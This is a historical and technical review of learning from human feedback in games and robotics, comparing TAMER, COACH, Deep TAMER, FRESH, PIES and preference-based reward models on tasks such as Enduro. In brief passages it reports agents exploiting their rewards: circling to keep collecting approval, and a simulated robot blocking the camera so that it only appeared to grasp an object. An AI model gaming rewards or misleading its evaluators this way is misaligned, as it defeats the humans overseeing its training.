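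In the other test game, Tetris, nine people each trained agents. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone's own attempt with Sarsa(λ), which learned from the game's reward, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. But a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of players by selection, had reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

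The results for Mountain Car were similar but less pronounced. Agents trained by 19 people did better than a well-tuned Sarsa(λ) agent for the first five episodes and about as well after that. The agents of the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind. Knox and Stone concluded that human training gets an agent to a good policy quickly, while a well-tuned agent that learns from the game's reward does better in the long run.

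### Why mostly positive rewards lead to circling

TAMER ignores future approval, which is equivalent to using a discount factor γ of 0. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone examined what happens when an agent treats approval as ordinary reward and tries to maximize it over time. They first looked at the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative in total.

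People's habit of encouraging a learner causes trouble in any game that ends when the agent reaches the goal, because the approval ends too. Suppose an agent can earn an average of 0.5 per step by going in circles. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50, so a reward of 1 for reaching the goal is far too small to make finishing worthwhile. Without discounting, circling forever has infinite value. The bicycle went round in circles for the same reason, but its reward came from a faulty formula rather than from people.

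To test this, Knox and Stone used each of the approval functions that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers as the reward for new agents with various discount factors. Without discounting, all 19 agents ended up failing to reach the goal within the 400 steps allowed. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 failed. The undiscounted agents collected more predicted approval per episode than the agents with a discount factor of 0, which did much better at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five were going round in circles.

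Knox and Stone acknowledge that these trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate approval, and might have rewarded a more far-sighted agent differently. Still, earlier researchers had all discounted human rewards heavily, mostly with factors between 0.7 and 0.9, apparently without noticing the pattern. The one exception used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its full value. Knox and Stone's *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015) found that positive rewards cause trouble even in tasks that continue after the goal, if the agent updates its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones.

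### COACH and feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action stays roughly the same. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with an online experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. Each participant first learned that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same safe but needlessly long route. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

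People whose dog had behaved badly in the earlier episodes gave the first step of this third episode an average of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among people whose dog had been alright and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. The state and the action were identical in all three cases, but people praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage, which also changes with the agent's policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −5 once the agent has learned to take the best one. The advantage of the best action shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so a trainer can gradually stop praising it.

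The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's feedback in place of the estimated advantage in the policy-gradient update, so the agent doesn't have to learn a value function. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is the usual policy-gradient method, and the policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change would improve.

The dog experiment supports this only in part. For a dog that always takes the long route, taking it once more has an advantage of exactly zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The theory also predicts the harshest ratings for a good dog that gets worse, but those ratings didn't differ significantly from the ratings of the alright dog. So people do judge behaviour relative to what they have seen before, but the numbers they give aren't advantages in the strict sense. They may have been punishing the alright dog for failing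 to improve. (The regret model of the 2020s, in contrast, compares behaviour with perfect play.)

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. In one test, the trainer gave a TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, which added up to a strong signal. When the trainer later rewarded it only once for staying still, the robot drove off. The single reward was lower than the predicted reward, so TAMER reduced its estimate for staying still until moving forward had a higher estimate. In COACH, by contrast,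 any positive signal makes the action more likely.

This clearly demonstrates a flaw in TAMER, but it is weaker evidence for COACH as a general method. The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used styles of feedback that suit COACH, such as praising less as the robot improved. Sophie's trainers, by contrast, gave more rewards per action as training went on, because they saw that the rewards were working. The robot tasks also had no score, so they can't show whether a person's feedback trains a better player than a game's own reward.

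### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues did make that comparison in *Deep TAMER* (2017), using the Atari game Bowling. The player moves up or down to choose a position, releases the ball, and can then make it curve once. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling but with no extra balls after the tenth frame, so the maximum is 270. Several deep learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 points after days of training.

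Deep TAMER replaces TAMER's linear function with a neural network that takes screen images as input. A person can't give enough feedback in a few minutes to train such a network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained its first part beforehand, on images from random play, to compress two screens (51,200 numbers) into 100 numbers. The feedback then only had to train a small network that took those 100 numbers as input. The system also stored all the feedback and trained on it repeatedly.

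In the Deep TAMER experiment, nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, typically sending around 1,000 signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and an expert player's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported in *FRESH* that Deep TAMER's average score was about 180, against roughly 150 for the expert.

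The trainers' timing helps to explain the result. They tended to give feedback after seeing how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Deep TAMER spread credit evenly over about the last four seconds, which covered those actions. With the shorter delay assumed in the original TAMER work, agents trained by eight people did worse. The game awards points later than the trainers did. According to Xiao and colleagues, a player who knocks down all the pins in one turn gets those points only at the end of the next turn, together with the next turn's points. The trainers judged much the same thing as the score, the number of fallen pins, but soon enough for the agent to connect their feedback with the right action.

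Warnell and colleagues ran two standard methods that train on the game score, Double DQN (a refinement of DQN) and A3C (a policy-gradient method), for the same 15 minutes, and neither learned anything useful. At 20 frames per second, 15 minutes is about 18,000 steps, whereas these methods normally train for 50 to 100 million. The comparison is reasonable if human time is what matters, but it is weak evidence of how well the score could eventually train an agent. The published results after full training, at most 70 points, are better evidence because those agents had several thousand times as much experience.

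Deep TAMER differed from the agents trained on the game's score in more than its reward. It predicts a person's approval and acts on that prediction immediately, and it began with a network that could already summarise the screen. The other agents had to learn to interpret the screen and plan ahead from the score alone. Nobody trained a Deep TAMER agent on automatic signals, such as the number of pins that had just fallen. That test would have shown how much of the gain came from people's judgement and how much from immediate rewards and an easier learning problem.

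### Adding human labels to the score

FRESH, the method of Xiao and colleagues, keeps the game score and adds human feedback to it. The person watches recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary, and labels actions and states as good or bad, or says that they can't tell. A neural network with ten output branches for actions and ten for states learns to predict the labels, and the amount of disagreement among the branches serves as a measure of its uncertainty. The agent then trains on

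r = game reward + 0.2 · r_action + 0.1 · r_state

where r_action is 1 if the agent takes the action that the network considers best, and r_state is 1 if it arrives in a state that the network considers good. Each is 0 otherwise, or when the branches disagree too much.

Training began with 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, a downhill race in which the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end. The person added more labels every 30 episodes. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many hours the labeling took. Over five runs, the agent scored an average of 187 in Bowling, compared with 70.5 for Double DQN. In Skiing it scored −4,400, about the same as a human expert and much better than the methods trained on the score alone.

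This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward, because the FRESH agent is a form of Double DQN. But Xiao and colleagues took the other agents' scores from earlier publications and used a newer network design for their own agent. They didn't report a run of that agent without human labels. The closest is a Bowling run in which the agent received the game score and labels for states only, and it failed to reach a high score. With labels for actions only, it did almost as well as with both kinds. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the action labels, not from the newer network alone.

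Xiao and colleagues also simplified the game score in these experiments. Like the designers of DQN, they clipped the rewards so that any gain counts as 1. In Bowling, a turn that knocks down one pin earns as much as one that knocks down nine, so an agent trained only on this signal gains little by aiming well. Also in 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Bowling and Skiing, with no human labels. It trained on the game scores and a bonus for novelty, over tens of billions of frames. The scores of both games can therefore train a good player if the agent explores better and gets far more experience.

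FRESH also had the old problem of circling. Its trainers gave about five "bad" labels for every "good" one, whereas earlier trainers had mostly given praise. But the formula turns a bad label into 0 and a good one into a bonus, so the agent could still earn reward by repeating itself. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for whenever the screen hardly changed. They suggested that turning the network's output into a potential would be a more principled solution.

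### Turning advice into a potential

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged when the added reward is a difference of potentials, but people's approval rarely comes that way. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any advice into that form. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the method doesn't work as claimed.

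The 2015 method gives a potential Φ(s, a) to each pair of a state and an action, and learns it while the agent plays. If the adviser gives a reward R_adv for an action, the method corrects the potential by a fraction of the error

−R_adv + γ · Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

When the potential has converged and this error is zero, the shaping reward γ · Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R_adv. The agent therefore receives exactly the advice, in what appears to be the safe form.

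However, this potential depends on the action as well as the state, so each action's value falls by its own Φ(s, a), and the agent has to add that number back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential needed adding back, so setting it to zero made any correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues found that this holds only for the first step, after which the agent has to add back the current potential. Without this correction, once the method has settled, it amounts to adding the advice to the reward as a plain bonus, and a plain bonus can change which policy is best.

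They tested this on a two-by-two grid with an adviser program that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route with the 2015 method, even when it explored more. The correction fixed this, but good advice then no longer helped and instead slowed learning. This happens because good advice keeps pushing the potential of the recommended actions further below zero. The agent adds back the latest, lowest value, but its earlier shaping rewards were based on higher values, so it becomes biased against the recommended actions.

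Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of values from the game and another from the advice, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of episodes, after which the agent uses only the game's values. With PIES, the agent found the best route in the small grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in a larger grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. All the advice came from simple programs, such as one that rewarded every move right or down, so these tests didn't include the habits of human trainers.

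The result also depended on how fast the advice faded. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues had bad advice fade over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but someone training an agent usually doesn't know in advance whether the advice is good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that an agent on a fixed schedule may waste effort on bad advice or drop good advice too soon.

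## 2017, when rewards learned from short clips first beat a game's score

The people who trained Deep TAMER to bowl could watch all of their agents' training. Nobody can do that for an Atari agent that trains for 50 million steps, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at 15 steps per second. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people judge a small sample of the play, trained a neural network to predict their judgements of the rest, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. The researchers hoped only to do nearly as well as an agent that trains on the real score, but on a few tasks their agents did better.

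### Acting, judging and fitting at the same time

The method has three parts that run in parallel. The agent plays, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise predicted reward. The system sends pairs of clips from this play to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair. The *reward model*, the network that predicts these choices, trains on the answers so far. The agent then gets its reward from the updated model, its behaviour changes, and the next clips show the new behaviour.

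Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these cope better with a reward that keeps changing during training. For Atari games they used A2C, a version of A3C in which parallel copies of the agent update together. For simulated robots they used TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The agent had to learn its goal from the human judgements alone, so the experimenters removed other clues. They blacked out the on-screen score and, in the racing game Enduro, the speedometer. They also hid the end of each episode from the agent, because a game that stops when the player dies would reveal that dying matters. To find out how much the people contributed, they ran the same method with *synthetic labels*, for which a program chose the clip with the higher hidden score.

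Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task and then spent three to five seconds on each comparison. Each Atari agent trained with human raters used 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the raters saw at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the agent's experience.

### From a choice to a reward

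The reward model gives a number for every step of play. In Atari games it works from the last four screens, so it can detect movement. To predict which of two clips a person will prefer, Christiano and colleagues add up these numbers over each clip. If the sums are S₁ and S₂, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(S₁) / ( exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Here the difference between the two sums predicts how likely each clip is to be chosen, and equal sums give a probability of 0.5.

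Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people actually gave become as probable as possible. Let μ be 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and 1/2 if they called it a tie. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −μ · log P − (1 − μ) · log(1 − P)

and the total loss is the sum over all stored comparisons. Raters can also answer that they can't tell, in which case the system discards the pair.

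Suppose the model's rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. P is then e² / (e² + e), or 0.731. But people sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers would favour the first clip, so the probability becomes 0.9 · P + 0.05, the form given in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues. In the example, this is 0.708. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −log 0.708, or 0.345. If they prefer the second, the loss is 1.231, and training pushes the two sums closer together.

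The allowance for errors is most useful when the model is confident. If the sums differ by 10 and the rater presses the wrong key, the loss without the allowance is about 10, or 29 times the example's 0.345, so one slip could distort the model a good deal. The allowance caps the loss from any single answer at −log 0.05, or about 3.

Comparisons don't determine the reward's average level. Both clips have the same number of steps, so adding 1 to every step's reward changes neither the difference between their sums nor the prediction. In a game that ends, such a constant could make the agent put off the ending, as Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents did. Christiano and colleagues shifted the model's output so that its average was zero. Their Atari agents also experienced play as one endless episode, so a constant would add the same amount to every policy's return. The researchers also rescaled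 the output to a fixed spread, which let them keep the learning algorithm's usual settings.

A preference also doesn't show which of the 25 steps in a 1.7-second clip made it better. The model has to learn this credit assignment from many comparisons, by giving higher rewards to whatever appears more often in the preferred clips.

A neural network trained on only a few thousand answers may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers, and averaged their normalised outputs. They tested each model on the answers left out of its sample, about 37% of the total. When a model did much worse on these than on the answers it had trained on, the system strengthened a penalty on large weights.

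### Why comparisons, and why two seconds

Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare clips rather than score each one, for example out of ten, because people found it much easier to be consistent with comparisons. They also tested this choice without people, by having a program report each clip's exact total reward and training the model to predict it. Exact totals contain more information than comparisons, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there varied widely in size, which makes totals hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the experimenters had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

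The length of the clips was a compromise. On the robot tasks, agents did much worse with the same number of labels when raters compared single moments instead of clips. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest clips for which this proportion held, which were one to two seconds long.

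### When to ask, and about which clips

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari agent cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Labels therefore cost more than computing, so the timing of requests for them mattered.

The first 500 Atari comparisons came from an agent that acted at random. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell roughly in proportion to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of frames played so far, in millions. The rate fell to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The early labels gave the agent a usable reward from the start, and the later ones covered situations that only a better player reaches.

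To see whether the later labels were necessary, the researchers collected all the synthetic labels at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same strokes. A random player loses nearly every point, so its clips presumably contain many examples of losing and hardly any of winning. The reward model learned only the part of the goal that those clips showed, and the agent maximised that.

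Later labels can correct such mistakes only if the raters notice them. OpenAI's account of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

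The method for choosing clips was less successful. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each of the three reward models predict which clip the rater would prefer, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions differed most. For example, it would choose a pair where the models gave the first clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 probability of being preferred over a pair where they all gave 0.8. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues also found no improvement over random choice, and went back to it because maintaining several models slowed their updates.

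One weakness of this rule is that it selects questions where the reward model is uncertain, whether or not the answers would help the agent. For example, the models' predictions may differ on two ways of crashing when the agent is about to stop crashing altogether. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the system should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answers, but left this to later work.

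*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines a simpler version of the problem, in which a label's effect on the policy can be measured directly. A Q-learning agent learns from a fixed record of past play that contains no rewards. The experimenter may look up the true reward in a limited number of states, and the reward in every other state is set to zero. The goal is to find the set of states whose rewards lead to the best policy.

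They compared several rules of thumb for choosing which states' rewards to look up, and none was best everywhere. In a grid with a cliff, where the experimenter could look up rewards in 30% of the states, picking states at random led to an average return of −1,275, and picking those that appeared most often in the record led to −463. Picking one state at a time, retraining, and favouring the states that the new policy visited did far better, with −93. But in a world of two rooms with a narrow passage between them, picking at random was best. With rewards for half the states, it reached a return of 0.7, against 0.2 for the other rules, which tended to leave out the passage because the record contained few visits to it.

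Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best sets of states to label by trying out different sets and measuring the resulting policies. The best sets contained states along the best route and, where chance could push the agent off it, nearby states from which it could get back. They also included states with penalties, even when the experimenter could look up only a few rewards. These labels were exact rewards for single states, and no reward model generalised from one state to another, so the findings apply to clip comparisons only by analogy. They give another reason to keep asking for feedback on the current agent's play, as Christiano and colleagues did, but also suggest that this can miss important states the agent seldom visits.

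### Two clips without a point

A person's judgement of a clip can be more useful than the score because a person can distinguish between clips that earn no points. In one clip from early in an Enduro run, the car sits at the side of the road. In another, it speeds up and closes in on the car ahead, but the clip ends before it overtakes. Neither clip earns a point, so a program that compares them by score labels them a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest when the predicted rewards in each clip add up to the same total, so this label trains the reward model to treat the clips as equally good.

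A person prefers the clip in which the car is closing in on another. If the model initially predicted equal total rewards for the two clips, it gave this preference a probability of 0.5. Training then raises the total for the preferred clip and lowers the other. After enough such answers, the model gives a higher reward for closing in, which is reward shaping even if the raters don't know the term. The agent receives this reward as soon as it closes in, without having to wait for an overtaking move it may never make by chance.

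Ties between clips with no reward were fairly common in games with rare points, but they never made up a large majority of the labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model also learns something from ties, as long as there aren't too many.

The learned reward need not be a difference of potentials. A rater who likes to see a car closing in could teach the agent to drop back and close in again, like the bicycle that rode in circles. But this habit would appear in later clips, and a rater who saw it next to a clip of a car overtaking would probably prefer the overtaking. That preference would change the learned reward, which can't happen with a bonus that a designer has fixed in advance.

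### Robots, and who did the shaping

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 synthetic labels, the agents learned less stably than agents trained on the true reward but performed nearly as well on all eight tasks. With 1,400 labels, they performed slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward.

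No person took part in those runs, so human insight can't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues suggest the learned reward was slightly better shaped, because the model gives positive reward to any behaviour that typically comes before high reward. For example, if a robot has to crouch before it leaps forward, the crouch will often appear in clips with a high total reward. The model may then reward the crouch itself, although the true reward is only for moving forward.

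This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because the researchers gave the agents trained on the learned reward an extra bonus for varying their actions, to help them cope with a changing reward. An agent that explores more may do better for that reason alone, and the difference was small.

Human labels mostly did slightly worse than synthetic ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run to the right, where human labels did significantly better. The written instructions help to explain this. Raters were to look first at whether the robot was standing upright and, failing that, at how high its centre was. They were to prefer the robot moving faster to the right only if both robots were upright or neither was.

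The raters were therefore applying a shaping rule the researchers had written. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but only as one term in a sum, whereas the instructions told raters to put posture ahead of speed. A program could have applied the same rule to the robot's position and speed. Christiano and colleagues report no such run, so the result doesn't show that human raters were needed. It may show only that the researchers' instructions were better than the original designers' reward.

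Such hints didn't always help. Raters were also told to break ties by the height of the robot's centre for two other robots, Hopper and Walker, but human labels had no comparable advantage for them. The Ant result also compares a single run using human labels with the average of five runs using synthetic labels.

OpenAI also tested human feedback against a hand-written reward by training the Hopper robot to do backflips. One version learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The other used a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing, which multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depended on height and other measurements. Both robots learned to flip, but the researchers thought the one with the hand-written reward looked a lot less elegant. Backflips have no score to check that impression against, but the example shows how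 a person can recognise a good movement more easily than describe it in a formula.

### Games in which people had no advantage

In most of the seven Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often they did only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues give several possible reasons. People make mistakes, and different contractors may disagree about the same agent. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, so many labels could come from one short phase of training and cover only a narrow range of situations.

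Even agents trained on synthetic labels often did worse than agents trained on the game's score. They matched those agents or came close in BeamRider and Pong, and came close in Seaquest and Qbert but learned more slowly. They never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout.

Human labels worked worst in Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, while Ibarz and colleagues list a score of about 13,000 for the same method with 5,500 synthetic labels. People may have found the clips hard to judge, since a short look at Qbert can be confusing.

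The instructions may also have limited what people could add. Raters were asked to play each game for five minutes beforehand, then to choose the clip in which "better things happen" based only on what they saw, ignoring how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. These rules keep answers consistent, but they discourage raters from giving credit for a move that helps only later. That does no harm in a game where progress is visible within two seconds, as when one car closes in on another.

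### How Enduro awards its points

Enduro was the only Atari game in which Christiano and colleagues credited human shaping with training a better agent than the game's score did. They explained that A3C has difficulty learning Enduro because random exploration seldom leads it to pass other cars, and that synthetic labels have the same problem. Human raters, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The instructions asked them only to favour passing cars and not being passed, so the raters seem to have supplied the shaping themselves, unlike in Ant.

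This explanation works only if points are rare for a beginner, and published descriptions of the scoring conflict. Ibarz and colleagues write that the game awards points continuously, at a rate proportional to the car's speed. If so, the score would also reward speeding up, and a human rater would have little to add.

The Farama Foundation's *Enduro*, the official documentation for the Atari test environment, gives a different rule, under which the player earns one point for each vehicle overtaken. The player has to pass 200 cars on the first day of the race and 300 on each later day, or the game ends. *AA228 Final Report* (Schleede, Hsieh and Share, 2018), a Stanford student project, adds that the player loses a point whenever another car passes, but the total can't fall below zero.

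The rule that counts cars fits the results better. Several agents trained on the score ended up with exactly zero, which would be odd if any forward movement earned points. The two descriptions differ mainly for beginners, who have to catch up with another car before they can score. A good driver passes more cars the faster it goes, so its points arrive almost continuously and closely follow its speed.

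That is hard to do by accident, because only three of the game's nine actions press the accelerator, so an agent that picks actions at random is off it two-thirds of the time. Yet Schleede and colleagues found that simply holding the accelerator down without ever steering scored 16, while their own A2C agent never earned any net reward.

### A strong result against a weak learner

Christiano and colleagues plot the Enduro result as a learning curve and give no final score in the text, but they describe the agent trained with human labels as comparable to DQN, the deep Q-learning method. For context, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, lists scores for A3C, DQN and several refinements of DQN. A month after Christiano and colleagues' paper, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues published *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which compares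 A2C with a new policy-gradient method called PPO.

| Learning algorithm | What it trained on | Enduro score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Game score | −82.5 | *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| DQN | Game score | 475.6 | *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| Dueling network (a refinement of DQN) | Game score | 2,077.4 | *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
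| A2C | Game score | 0.0 | Schulman and colleagues |
| PPO | Game score | 758.3 | Schulman and colleagues |
| A2C | 5,500 synthetic labels | 0 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| A2C | 5,500 human labels | Comparable to DQN | Christiano and colleagues |

These scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only roughly. In the 2016 tests, the agents started from positions that human players had reached. This probably explains how A3C could score below zero, since it began ahead of some cars and could then fall behind them.

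The table supports Christiano and colleagues' claim that human labels beat the score for their learning algorithm. It also shows that the score was good enough to train other algorithms. PPO, with the same network design and reward as A2C, averaged 758.3 points after 10 million steps, while A2C scored none. The dueling network had reached more than four times DQN's score a year before the human-label experiment. Enduro's score was therefore a reasonable guide to good driving, and points were too rare only for learners that made little use of the few they found.

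It isn't clear what A2C lacked. PPO trains on each batch of play several times, and its objective stops rewarding further change in an action's probability once that probability has changed by a set fraction, such as 20%. This makes training more stable, but PPO isn't an exploration method.

Another possible reason is how far each algorithm looks ahead. Christiano and colleagues' A2C agent updated its policy after every five steps, a third of a second of play, and relied on its value function to estimate later rewards. That function isn't useful until the agent has passed some cars. PPO used 128 steps at a time, or about eight and a half seconds, although it gave little weight to the more distant rewards. A reward model that responds to every bit of progress would be especially helpful to an agent that looks only five steps ahead. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DQN looks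 only one step ahead and still learned the game, with the help of its stored experience.

DeepMind's account of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, called the Enduro results superhuman, but that depends on which human is used for comparison. An expert game tester whose recordings Ibarz and colleagues used averaged 641 points over five episodes, more than DQN's 475.6 but less than PPO's 758.3.

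Christiano and colleagues trained only one agent per game with human labels, but three per game with each of the other methods. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so one run is weak evidence of how large the advantage was or how reliably it would recur. However, A2C and A3C failed to learn Enduro from the score in several independent experiments, and a lucky start is unlikely to explain a run that matched DQN.

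A different task in the same game also provides some indirect support. The researchers used about 1,300 comparisons they made themselves to train an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly level for much of each episode, though changes in the background confused it. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, also used human labels to train an agent to drive alongside other cars. Both agents had to learn to keep up with traffic, which A2C had failed to learn from the score.

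If the learning algorithm was the main obstacle, a better one should also learn from synthetic labels, without human shaping. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues replaced A3C with a version of DQN, which scored about 1,600 with 6,800 synthetic labels.

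## 2018, when a different learner removed the advantage and human shaping did harm

The Enduro score of 1,600 comes from a larger study, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of an expert's play as well as comparisons of clips. Six of the games were also in the 2017 experiments. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents do very badly at them without demonstrations.

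Their learner was DQN with several refinements, including the dueling network. It stores its last million steps of play and trains on them repeatedly, each time recalculating the rewards with the latest reward model, so new labels also correct the rewards for old experience. This helps Q-learning cope with a changing reward, the problem that had led Christiano and colleagues to prefer policy-gradient methods.

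Agents with demonstrations began by imitating the expert. An extra term in the loss pushed the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin, and the demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer throughout training. In some runs the system also made *automatic labels* by pairing clips of the agent's earliest play with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

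Each agent trained for 50 million steps with up to 6,800 labels. Most of the labels were synthetic, with three runs per setting. Contractors labelled clips only for agents that had demonstrations but no automatic labels, and each of these conditions had only one run. At the researchers' estimate of 750 labels an hour, a full set took about nine hours.

### Enduro with another learner

Ibarz and colleagues list the following scores, most of them rounded. All the labels were synthetic, and the agents with both demonstrations and labels also had automatic labels.

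| Game | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN with demonstrations, 6,800 labels | DQN with demonstrations, game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | not listed | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | not listed | not listed | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
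| Private Eye | not listed | not listed | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues don't say who answered the comparisons for the A2C agents, but it must have been the program, for two reasons. They list A2C scores with 3,300 labels, a number Christiano and colleagues used only in synthetic runs. The Q*bert score of 13,000 also can't belong to the human-labelled agent, because that agent never got past the first level.

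In Enduro, DQN scored 1,400 with 3,400 labels, while A2C scored 0 with 3,300. The labels contained no information beyond the game's own score, yet DQN did more than twice as well as the expert. The human advantage of 2017 therefore depended on the learner. With the larger sets of labels, however, A2C did much better than DQN in Beamrider and Q*bert.

It is less clear that A2C failed because it explored badly. DQN also explores by acting at random, but after the first 100,000 steps it does so only 1% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If that action presses the accelerator, the agent may hold it down long enough to pass a few cars. An untrained A2C agent picks a nearly random action at every step. But DQN can also train many times on the few successes in its store, and these results don't separate the two effects.

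No DQN agent was trained on Enduro with human labels but without demonstrations, so the experiment that would settle the matter is missing. With demonstrations, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones. But the demonstrations hurt performance in this game because they kept pulling the agent toward a weaker driver's play. When the researchers phased out the imitation term, the Enduro score rose. The demonstrations could have hidden some benefit of human labels, but DQN clearly didn't need human shaping to learn the game.

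### Seven losses and two wins against the score

With demonstrations, the game's own score trained a better agent than the learned reward in seven of the nine games, including Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because the labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the agent trained on the score received it at every step. That is a good argument that labels are efficient, but it doesn't show that the learned reward is a better training signal than the score.

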